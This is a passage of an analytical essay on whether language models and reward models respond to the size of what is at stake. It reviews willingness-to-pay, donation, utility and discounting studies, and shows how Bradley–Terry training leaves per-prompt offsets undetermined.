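Models tend to set higher prices for larger everyday inconveniences. *Cash or Comfort?* had six models decide for a user whether to accept money for a longer wait, a longer walk, a delayed meal or a painful shock. Each prompt contained one offer and allowed only yes or no, and the study repeated every combination of payment and quantity five times. In most cases, there was a clear boundary between accepted and rejected offers, and the models required at least as much money for a longer wait or walk.

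A model's price may rise very little as the inconvenience grows. Price here means the payment at which the model accepts an inconvenience half the time. Llama 3.3 70B's price for a 60-minute wait was €0.96, but it also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Gemini 2.0 Flash also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, but its price for one hour was only €0.20. Over this range, Gemini's price could be rising roughly in proportion to time, while Llama's hardly seems to rise at all. These comparisons are rough because the study gives exact prices for only one quantity of each inconvenience.

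Llama's price for the hour also stayed suspiciously steady, at €0.92 or €0.96, whether the user was a man or a woman, whether the appointment was with a doctor or a hairdresser, and when the user asked in the first person. Perhaps the model accepts once the offer reaches a whole euro. That would explain why its price barely changes with the wording and why it doesn't depend on the length of the wait.

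Other prices moved a great deal when the wait stayed at 60 minutes:

- Mixtral 8x22B's price was €7.95 in the basic version, €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor and €2.10 when it was with a lawyer.
- Asking Mixtral to reason first lowered its price to €0.55.
- Gemini's price rose from €0.20 to €1.19 when the user asked in the first person.

In one case during debugging, changing a single space made Gemini reject an offer it had accepted. Because such small edits can change the answer, a tester needs to try many wordings of each prompt to find out whether the price changes with the number of minutes.

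The models also made mistakes when the quantity was zero. A user who doesn't have to wait at all should accept any payment, but every model turned down or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People are also wary of free offers because they imagine a hidden cost. As with the Kentucky horse farms, the respondent may have in mind a different quantity from the one stated. Asking the models to reason first removed much of this effect in the waiting scenario.

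*Cash or Comfort?* also allows a rough comparison between different kinds of inconvenience. Walking five kilometres takes about an hour, and five of the six models gave that walk and an hour's wait prices of a similar order. GPT-4o priced the wait at €5.32 and the walk at €22.25. The other models' prices suggest that price depends somewhat on the size of an inconvenience, even if it doesn't rise steadily as the inconvenience grows.

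*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* gives less information about scale. Models chose between pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price and six other features. Five of those features, such as the harbour view, had only two versions. The sixth, the floor number, could be 10, 18 or 26. The researchers estimated a single price per floor, which assumes that 16 extra floors are worth exactly twice as much as eight, so the estimate can't show whether the models value them that way.

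Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated willingness to pay was about 11 Hong Kong dollars for each higher floor, half the human figure of 22. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the effect of the floor wasn't statistically significant in either of the main runs. Swapping the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's estimate from 11 dollars to 4 and Llama's from 8 to 28. Each prompt showed both rooms, so even a direct comparison didn't produce a stable response to the floor.

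Wording again had large effects. Shortening the description of the hotel club roughly halved its price for all three models. Telling Gemini that the user was on a business trip at the company's expense raised its price per floor from 11 dollars to 994. A business traveller has reason to care less about cost, but almost 1,000 dollars a floor seems implausible as a valuation.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) calculated models' willingness to pay for shorter flights across all 64 combinations of six small formatting changes. Each quantity had only two levels, so the results give an average price per hour but, in the paper's words, "not a valuation curve". This design wouldn't reveal whether a model valued the first hour saved at $50 and the fifth at nothing.

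### One victim or three million

None of these tests changes the number of people who suffer. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) varied that number as part of a study of 16 models and almost 52,000 responses. Each prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars to charity. Six versions of the prompt gave the number of hungry children in Mali as 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million.

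The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million. The elasticity is

ln(2.38/3.29) / ln(3,000,000) ≈ –0.02,

so giving went slightly in the wrong direction over a huge range. Raiyan describes this as diminishing sensitivity, but that alone would make gifts rise more and more slowly, whereas these gifts fell.

The example prompts differ in more than the number of children. Raiyan's example about one child gives her name, Amara, and her age, while the example about 100,000 children has no names. Some of the extra generosity toward the one child may therefore be due to her name. The name probably isn't the whole explanation, because gifts declined fairly steadily as the number of children grew, rather than dropping only after the first step.

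A more basic problem is that a $5 gift feeds no more children when 3 million are hungry than when ten are, whereas the larger programme in the bird study saved more birds. A donor who cares only about how much good the money does could therefore reasonably give the same amount every time. The fall in gifts suggests that large numbers made the donation seem less worthwhile to the models, as they can for people, but it doesn't show how bad the models think each famine is.

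The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Gifts from Llama 3 70B fell steeply as the number of children rose, while those from Qwen3 235B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B were unrelated to the number. In another of Raiyan's experiments, Granite gave almost the full $5 whoever the victims were, so its gifts here may already have been too close to the maximum to rise.

A second experiment avoids the problem of the missing names. Its prompts requested help with medical treatment for either one child or eight. When they described every child in detail, the models gave an average of $3.60 to the single child and $3.59 to the eight. When they gave no personal details, the averages were $3.33 and $3.13. The fixed $5 is still a problem, because a few dollars can't treat eight times as many children. But the nearly identical gifts are a clear example of an output that doesn't vary with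 the number of people when each case appears alone.

Most of Raiyan's other experiments compare one named child with statistics about millions of people. They change the amount of personal detail and the number of victims at the same time, so they aren't scope tests. They do show how much the instructions matter:

| Instruction before answering | Gift to one named child | Gift to millions |
|---|---|---|
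| None | $3.00 | $2.83 |
| Think step by step about the situation and how many people could be helped | $3.26 | $2.84 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 |

Telling the models to consider how many people they could help raised the gift to the one child and left the gift to the millions almost unchanged. Only the instruction to reason about lives per dollar removed the gap. Results for individual models were also unstable. GPT-5.2 gave more to the named child when Raiyan minimised the randomness of its answers, but more to the millions when the randomness was higher.

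Seeing both causes together didn't make the models favour the larger one. When they could divide the $5 between a named girl, Rokia, and a fund for the millions affected by the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 on average, gave the fund $1.28 and kept $1.31. These averages add up to $5.06, which is more than rounding can explain, so the exact figures are doubtful, but Rokia's share was almost twice the fund's. A list was enough to make Kimi K2.5's and GPT-5 nano's ratings nearly proportional, but those models only had to put sums of money in order. The models in Raiyan's task had to weigh a larger number of people against a name and a story.

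## What do forced choices show about numbers of people and delay?

Forced choices can also compare numbers of people without names or stories. *Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between short descriptions of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued different numbers of lives. The models responded to the number, but each additional life seemed to count for less than the one before.

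### From choices to utilities

Each prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to indicate which one it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The main set contained 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many smaller open models.

The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", even after the swap. The researchers counted this as a tie, reasoning that a model with no preference settles on one letter. The utilities they estimated predicted other choices better when they counted these answers as ties.

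They converted the choices into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ{[μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]},

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is 84%.

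This single scale described the larger models' choices well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

### How ten American lives came to equal one Japanese life

To study numbers, the researchers described different quantities of the same good, such as lives in one country, and fitted a curve to their utilities:

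U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a determines how fast utility rises with the number N. Doubling the number always adds the same amount:

U(2N) − U(N) = a ln(2N) − a ln(N) = a ln(2) ≈ 0.69a.

Going from 10 lives to 20 therefore adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each life added in the larger step counts for a thousandth as much as each life added in the smaller one. Such diminishing marginal value is hard to defend for lives.

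The curve often fits closely, though the researchers dropped any good whose mean squared error was above 0.05. The utilities ran from about –3 to 3, and the remaining curves are typically off by no more than about 0.22. This rule removes goods whose utility changed irregularly with the number, but it would keep a good whose utility hardly changed at all.

The researchers used the curves to calculate exchange rates between goods. If N units of one good are worth as much to a model as M units of another, then

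a₁ ln(N) + b₁ = a₂ ln(M) + b₂,

which gives

M = exp{[a₁ ln(N) + b₁ − b₂] / a₂}.

By this method, one life in Japan had as much weight in GPT-4o's choices as about ten in the United States, and one atheist's life had as much as about ten Christians' lives.

A weak response to numbers makes these alarming ratios larger. If both utility curves have the same slope, a, the exchange rate for a single unit is exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]. Suppose a model's utility for one Japanese life is 0.46 higher than for one American life. If a is 1, it takes 1.6 American lives to make up the difference. If a is 0.2, it takes ten. The difference in utility between one Japanese life and one American life is the same in both cases, but utility rises more slowly with the number of Americans in the second.

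Ties could add to the problem. If a model won't rank lives by nationality and answers "A" every time, it will look indifferent between one person and 1,000. That flattens its utility curve, and on a nearly flat curve a tiny difference produces an enormous exchange rate.

### Worth, or telling outcomes apart?

All these choices put both outcomes in the same prompt. GPT-4o never rated ten lives on their own, so the researchers calculated the utility of ten lives from how often the model chose that outcome over others. As the numbers grow, models' ratings can stay almost flat when each outcome has its own prompt but rise nearly in proportion when the outcomes are listed together. The utility curve therefore doesn't predict whether an AI judge would grade a dosing mistake more severely for 1,000 patients than for one.

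Even for side-by-side choices, the logarithm may not describe how much the model values lives. The gap between two outcomes on a Thurstonian scale depends on how reliably the model picks one over the other. A model may choose unreliably because it values the outcomes similarly, or because it has trouble telling them apart.

Suppose a model values every life equally and always tries to save more people, but misjudges each number by a random percentage. It perceives N as N × e^ε, where ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its probability of choosing N lives over M is then

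P(N over M) = Φ{[ln(N) − ln(M)] / (s√2)}.

This is the Thurstonian formula with a mean utility of ln(N). The model picks 20 lives over 10 as often as it picks 20,000 over 10,000, because both are doublings. The fitted curve is therefore logarithmic, even though this model assigns exactly twice as much value to 20,000 lives as to 10,000.

Weber's law describes a similar pattern in people. The smallest difference a person can notice between two magnitudes is proportional to their size. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represented numbers, durations and distances internally with roughly logarithmic spacing. When the models compared quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell them apart, which is within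 the human range. Mistral didn't show a comparable threshold, and both models did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances.

Logarithmic spacing inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee logarithmic choices. These models are also much smaller than GPT-4o, which is unlikely to mistake 20,000 for less than 10,000. In a large model, the uncertainty is more likely to arise in comparisons between different goods, such as lives in two countries. Those comparisons may also determine most of the curve's shape, because if a model always prefers more lives to fewer in the same country, its choices within that country fit any rising curve equally well.

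The best evidence for the researchers' view that the utilities measure value comes from lotteries. They asked models to compare outcomes with lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results. There would be no obvious reason for this if utilities recorded only how easily a model tells outcomes apart. The evidence is weaker when the possible results have similar utilities, because any sensible value for the lottery will then be close to the average.

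Lotteries could also test the curve for lives. If a model's utility for lives is truly logarithmic, it should be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one person or 10,000, because

½ ln(1) + ½ ln(10,000) = ln(100).

A model that values every life equally would take the gamble, which saves about 5,000 people on average.

This objection is weaker against exchange rates than against the curve, because exchange rates depend on which outcomes tie, not on the distance between other outcomes. If GPT-4o really chooses one Japanese life as often as ten American lives, and isn't just repeating the same answer letter, it isn't treating the lives equally, whatever the shape of its curve.

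### Money now or more money later

For delay, the researchers had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay of n months, they estimated the multiple M(n) at which a model would choose the two options equally often. The weight a model gives to money n months away is 1/M(n). For example, if a model would choose $2,000 in a year as often as $1,000 now, its weight for 12 months is 0.5.

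The researchers compared two formulas for this weight:

exponential: e^(−rn)

hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kn).

Exponential discounting removes the same share of the remaining value with each month of delay, while hyperbolic discounting removes a larger share in the early months than in later ones. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

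The researchers conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". A hyperbolic curve does give the distant future more weight than an exponential curve that matches it at a shorter delay. If both give a weight of 0.45 to money 12 months away, the hyperbolic curve gives 0.14 to money 60 months away and the exponential one only 0.02. But a model's patience also depends on k, which sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a hyperbolic curve halves the value after one month and leaves less than 2% after 60 months.

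Each prompt contained one immediate and one delayed sum, and the length of the delay changed only between prompts. Because the model never saw 12 months and 60 months together, the experiment is closer to an external scope test than a direct choice between 10 and 20 lives is. But money is a poor stand-in for harm. People have good reason to discount later money because they can invest $1,000 received today, but that reason doesn't apply to a later poisoning.

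Some newer evidence also suggests that models are patient. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire in which each item offers a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later, with varying delays. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a model would give up $100 today for $150 in 100 days, while a typical person would want about $230.

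Another of their tests suggests that such patience can be superficial. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. The researchers varied the larger sum, the user's deadline, and the order and labels of the options. When the deadline was one to five years, the ten-year option would arrive too late, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose it about half the time. It chose mostly by the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. The model had processed the deadline, because deadlines from seconds to centuries formed an ordered pattern in its internal activity.

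Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that score with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. The result therefore weakens claims about patience in small models more than it weakens the claim in *Utility Engineering*, which concerned larger models.

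*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) challenges this more directly. Each of its prompts offered a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and the sums and delays varied from prompt to prompt. A model should choose the later sum more often as the premium for waiting grows, and less often as the wait gets longer. Most of the models, including several with extended reasoning, didn't follow this pattern. *Utility Engineering* excluded models without consistent discount curves from its main analysis, so its hyperbolic curves may describe only the more consistent models.

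GPT-4o's own consistency also seems to depend on how researchers ask. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between up to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model had to name the first question at which it would switch to waiting. Both delays appeared in every prompt and never changed between prompts, so the study can't show how models respond to longer delays. It does show how unstable a single comparison can be:

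- GPT-4o's answers to the same question were scattered, and it discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented.
- Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial.
- Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini became clearly more patient or less patient when told to.

These results make it risky to treat GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve as a fixed trait of the model. They don't refute the curve, because naming a switching point in a list is a different task from choosing between two sums.

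People discount large delayed sums less steeply than small ones, so an experiment with $1,000 may not show how a model would treat $1 million. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) separates the effects of size and delay. Each prompt contains an immediate sum and a delayed one. Between prompts, the researchers change the delay or multiply both sums by the same factor. If only the ratio between the sums matters, multiplying both should leave the choice unchanged. The researchers also write "in 365 days" where possible, since "in a year" may bring the calendar to mind.

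### The same choice in a news article or a video script

*Utility Engineering* treats utilities as stable properties of a model and gives some reason for doing so. GPT-4o's utilities changed little with translated prompts, reworded questions, relabelled options or a long stretch of software code before the question.

None of these changes gave the model a different task, which might also affect its answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers with those to the question alone. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

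The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of seven regions. It didn't do so for any region when it was asked the bare question or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

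Sensitivity to wording did not fully explain this. In a related task, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt.

Exchange rates varied more across contexts than the broad order did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this spread is probably noise, because it is measured between the largest and smallest of five estimates, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

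These ratios differ from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, which count units of a good. The ratio of the utility of a life to the utility of a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, which follows only if utility is proportional to money. If utility is logarithmic in quantity, a small change in utility can change the exchange rate much more. For example, if a change of context doubled the utility gap behind an exchange rate of ten lives to one, the new rate would be 100 to one.

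The study's results fit the broad claim that models rank outcomes consistently, but they contradict the claim that a model has one fixed exchange rate between lives. They can't show whether context changes how a model responds to the numbers at stake, because the study's outcomes about human life always involved one death or one additional year of life.

### Do preferred outcomes make models try harder?

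A model might reliably choose an outcome but do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first estimated each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a particular country. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fit.

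The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. AI judges compared pairs of texts without seeing the sponsor's promise.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text whose win rate appears | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high or one it ranks low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
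| A plea for effort or no plea | Plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" at the task | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome that it ranked highly didn't improve its writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better texts than a competition with no stated outcome. A plea for effort did improve the texts, so the models had room to do better. They also didn't ignore the sponsor's cause entirely, since they wrote worse texts for harmful causes. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

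Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has goals it will work towards. But the models compared two outcomes when they revealed their preferences, while each writing prompt contained only one. The lack of an effect on the writing may come partly from this switch to single evaluation. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional, or write as well as it normally does whatever the prize, which is a reasonable policy for a translator.

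*Utility Engineering* did find a link between models' utilities and their behaviour. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured effort. They also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

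A model's choices in one setting can sometimes predict its choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models 24 personas and estimated how much weight each gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how the models played three games about shared resources and risks, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. Models may therefore have preferences that carry over between similar situations, even where standard tests measure them badly.

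## Can a reward model trained on comparisons record stakes across prompts?

A forced choice between outcomes can compare 10 lives with 20 lives in the same prompt, but the two answers in a preference pair used to train a reward model almost always concern the same patients. This limits what the reward model can learn about stakes, and we can derive the limit without an experiment.

### The prompt offset

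Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed to rank players from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores r to make the choices of the annotators, who may be people or other models, as probable as possible.

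Now add some amount c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The difference between two answers becomes

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The prompt offset is the part of a score that all answers to a prompt share. Changing it doesn't affect how well the scores fit the comparison data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that it also doesn't affect rankings within a prompt, or benchmark results based on those rankings.

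But it does change the scope test. If y is the careless dose answer, the difference between its scores for 1,000 patients and for one becomes

r(x₁₀₀₀, y) − r(x₁, y) + c(x₁₀₀₀) − c(x₁).

Suppose a reward model scores the careless answer −1 in both cases. A second model that adds 3 to every answer about 1,000 patients fits the same comparisons equally well, but scores the larger mistake +2. A third model that subtracts 3 also fits them equally well, but scores it −4. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the number of patients from one that responds to it in the wrong direction or one that responds in the right direction.

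Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that under certain conditions, and with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward "up to an additive constant". If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant.

### What ends up in the offset

A trained reward model still produces some offset for every prompt, because one network computes all the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and about zero for human helpfulness ratings of the same answers.

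Some of this variation is useful. In another dataset, HelpSteer, the researchers took 378 prompts with four answers each and kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. They then subtracted the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt from each score, which removes most of the offset, and selected again. The answers selected the second time were less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points.

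An offset can therefore carry information about quality even when the training data do not determine it, probably because the network reuses what it has learned. If clear explanations raise an answer's score relative to its rivals on one prompt, they will probably also raise it relative to answers to other prompts. The number of patients need not have a similar effect, because it never differs between the two answers in a training pair.

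The offset also depends on things a tester wouldn't want it to, such as prompt length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All the released reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated answers in the two halves about equally helpful. An extra sentence about the 1,000 patients might therefore lower the score simply by making the prompt longer.

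### A font and a dose

The difference between two answers to one prompt is better determined than the offset. Stakes might show up there instead, since choosing the careful dose over the careless one matters more when 1,000 patients will receive it. But Bradley–Terry training fits this gap to how often annotators agree. If 90% of them prefer the first answer, the fitted gap is

ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

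Suppose annotators compare two answers to a prompt about which font suits a party invitation, and 90% prefer the same one. They also compare two answers to a prompt about the dose for 1,000 patients with failing kidneys, and 90% prefer the careful answer while the other 10% overlook the kidneys. The gap in reward between the two answers is 2.2 for both prompts. If 99% agreed about the font, its gap would be 4.6, more than twice the gap for the dose.

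*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

A defender of the model could reply that people agree more when more is at stake. This is true under the model's own assumptions. In the version that Sun and colleagues spell out, each annotator's view of an answer is its true value plus a personal bias, and the difference between two biases has the same spread for every prompt. A larger difference in value then produces more agreement. But if the spread is s(x) and can vary between prompts, the fitted gap is

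[u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] / s(x),

where u is the true value. A difference of 1 with a spread of 0.45 and a difference of 1,000 with a spread of 450 both give 2.2. In the dose example, the annotators who choose the careless answer do so because they missed the kidneys. There is no obvious reason for fewer of them to miss the kidneys when the prompt mentions more patients.

The gap is even harder to interpret in real datasets, which usually contain only one choice for each pair of answers. Nobody knows whether 60% or 99% of people would agree with that choice, so the reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs. If everyone agrees on a type of question, the formula gives an infinite gap, and the gap the model actually learns depends on details such as when training stops.

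Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only choices of this kind can always find the model a developer would prefer. For example, two developers might both prefer the careful dose and the same font, but one cares mostly about doses and the other mostly about fonts. The only models available are A, which gets only the dose right, and B, which gets only the font right. The developers would label every pair of answers identically, so any method would give them both the same model, and one of them would get the model they like less.

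### What training does with the scores

When developers use a reward model to train a language model, they usually reward high scores and penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels. The offset has no effect on the trained model's answers.

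Training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 1 and a gap of 2.2, the odds of the better font and of the careful dose both become about nine times as high. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would still give the careless dose about 10% of the time.

Many training methods use an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The offset is in both terms, so it cancels again. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and usually divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the effect on rewards from a hypothetical reward model that does record stakes, with two good and two bad answers to each prompt.

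| | Rewards | Minus the average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Dose for 1,000 patients | 0, 0, −1,000, −1,000 | 500, 500, −500, −500 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The division removes the thousandfold difference in the gap, so the two prompts would have equal weight in this form of training even with a perfect measure of harm.

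Developers can leave out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained this way, with only the average reward subtracted. The purpose was to avoid magnifying trivial differences, not to preserve information about stakes. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgements favoured the same answer, so the remaining spread was small. Leaving out the division would preserve information about stakes only if the rewards contained it.

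### When the missing information matters

This isn't a problem when a system only chooses among answers to one prompt. If a hospital generates ten answers to the dose question and sends the highest-scoring one, the careful answer has to score above the careless ones, but its score doesn't have to be comparable with scores for other questions.

In the formula for the ideal trained model, each prompt has its own solution, so improving one answer never makes another worse, but real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so it can. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had made trade-offs between prompts using data that contained no information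 about which prompts mattered more.

The same problem arises when a developer compares two versions of an assistant by their average reward on the same prompts. The offsets cancel because both versions answer the same questions. But a gain of 2.2 on the font question still makes up for a loss of 2.2 on the dose question, so the average can stay constant while the assistant becomes more dangerous.

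If the versions answer different prompts, the offsets matter too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts and ranked the models by average reward. They did this for 20 different assignments of mixes to models. Depending on the reward model, between 0 and 12 of the 20 rankings differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts.

Applying a fixed threshold is the riskiest use of a reward model's scores. If a hospital sends every answer that scores below zero to a pharmacist, and the reward model gives −1 to the careless answer for one patient and +2 to the same answer for 1,000, the pharmacist will see only the smaller mistake. Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the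 answers for five of the six models. Some of this increase may be correct, since the newer answers could be better.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities before anyone uses the scores for safety decisions. This can make a threshold easier to interpret. But a layer that receives only the score can't distinguish between two prompts with the same score, and the probability that an answer is wrong doesn't depend on how many people would follow it.

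### Data that could restore the stakes

Other kinds of training data would determine more of the score. Some fix the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, some fix the difference in scores between prompts, and some fix both.

| Training data | Gap between answers to one prompt | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between answers to one prompt | Reflects agreement | Not determined |
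| Prices for a better answer to one prompt | Reflects the price | Not determined |
| Choices between answers to different prompts | Reflects agreement | Reflects agreement |
| Absolute ratings of single answers | Reflects the ratings | Reflects the ratings |

The smallest change to the usual method is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. When they choose between answer y₁ to prompt x₁ and answer y₂ to prompt x₂, the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues tested this on two datasets of helpful and harmless conversations with six language models. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either within prompts or between randomly paired prompts, and had each reward model pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. The reward models trained across prompts picked better answers. Their advantage was largest when the answers to each prompt were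 of similar quality, which makes comparisons within a prompt uninformative.

These results are weak evidence about stakes. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, and their own offsets may be arbitrary. The final test also compared answers only within a prompt. Human annotators would need instructions to compare harm rather than writing quality. Even then, the fitted gap would measure how many people agreed that the mistake affecting 1,000 patients was worse, not how much worse they thought it was.

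Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure the size of an improvement directly. They showed annotators two answers to a prompt and asked what they would pay to get the better one, collecting more than 25,000 judgements. If the price is w, training minimises

[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) − w]².

Each prompt's offset still cancels, but the reward gap between two responses can now be larger for a question about a dose than for one about a font. The annotators reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses.

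In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. Training with prices favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for training with plain choices. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained one language model on prices and another on choices:

| Share of held-out cases where the model favours the preferred answer | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
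|---|---|---|
| All cases equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on prices was right about as often as the one trained on plain choices, but it was right more often on the cases that people valued most and less often on style. Plain choices can't guide this kind of trade-off. The gains are small, though, and the prices don't necessarily measure harm. People will pay to avoid a useless answer even when it is harmless. In the paper's example of a high price, one answer explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message.

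Prices also have the same problem as the bird study. An annotator who sees the dose question only for 1,000 patients may offer about as much for the careful answer as another who sees it only for one patient. A reward model trained on those prices would then learn the annotators' insensitivity to scale.

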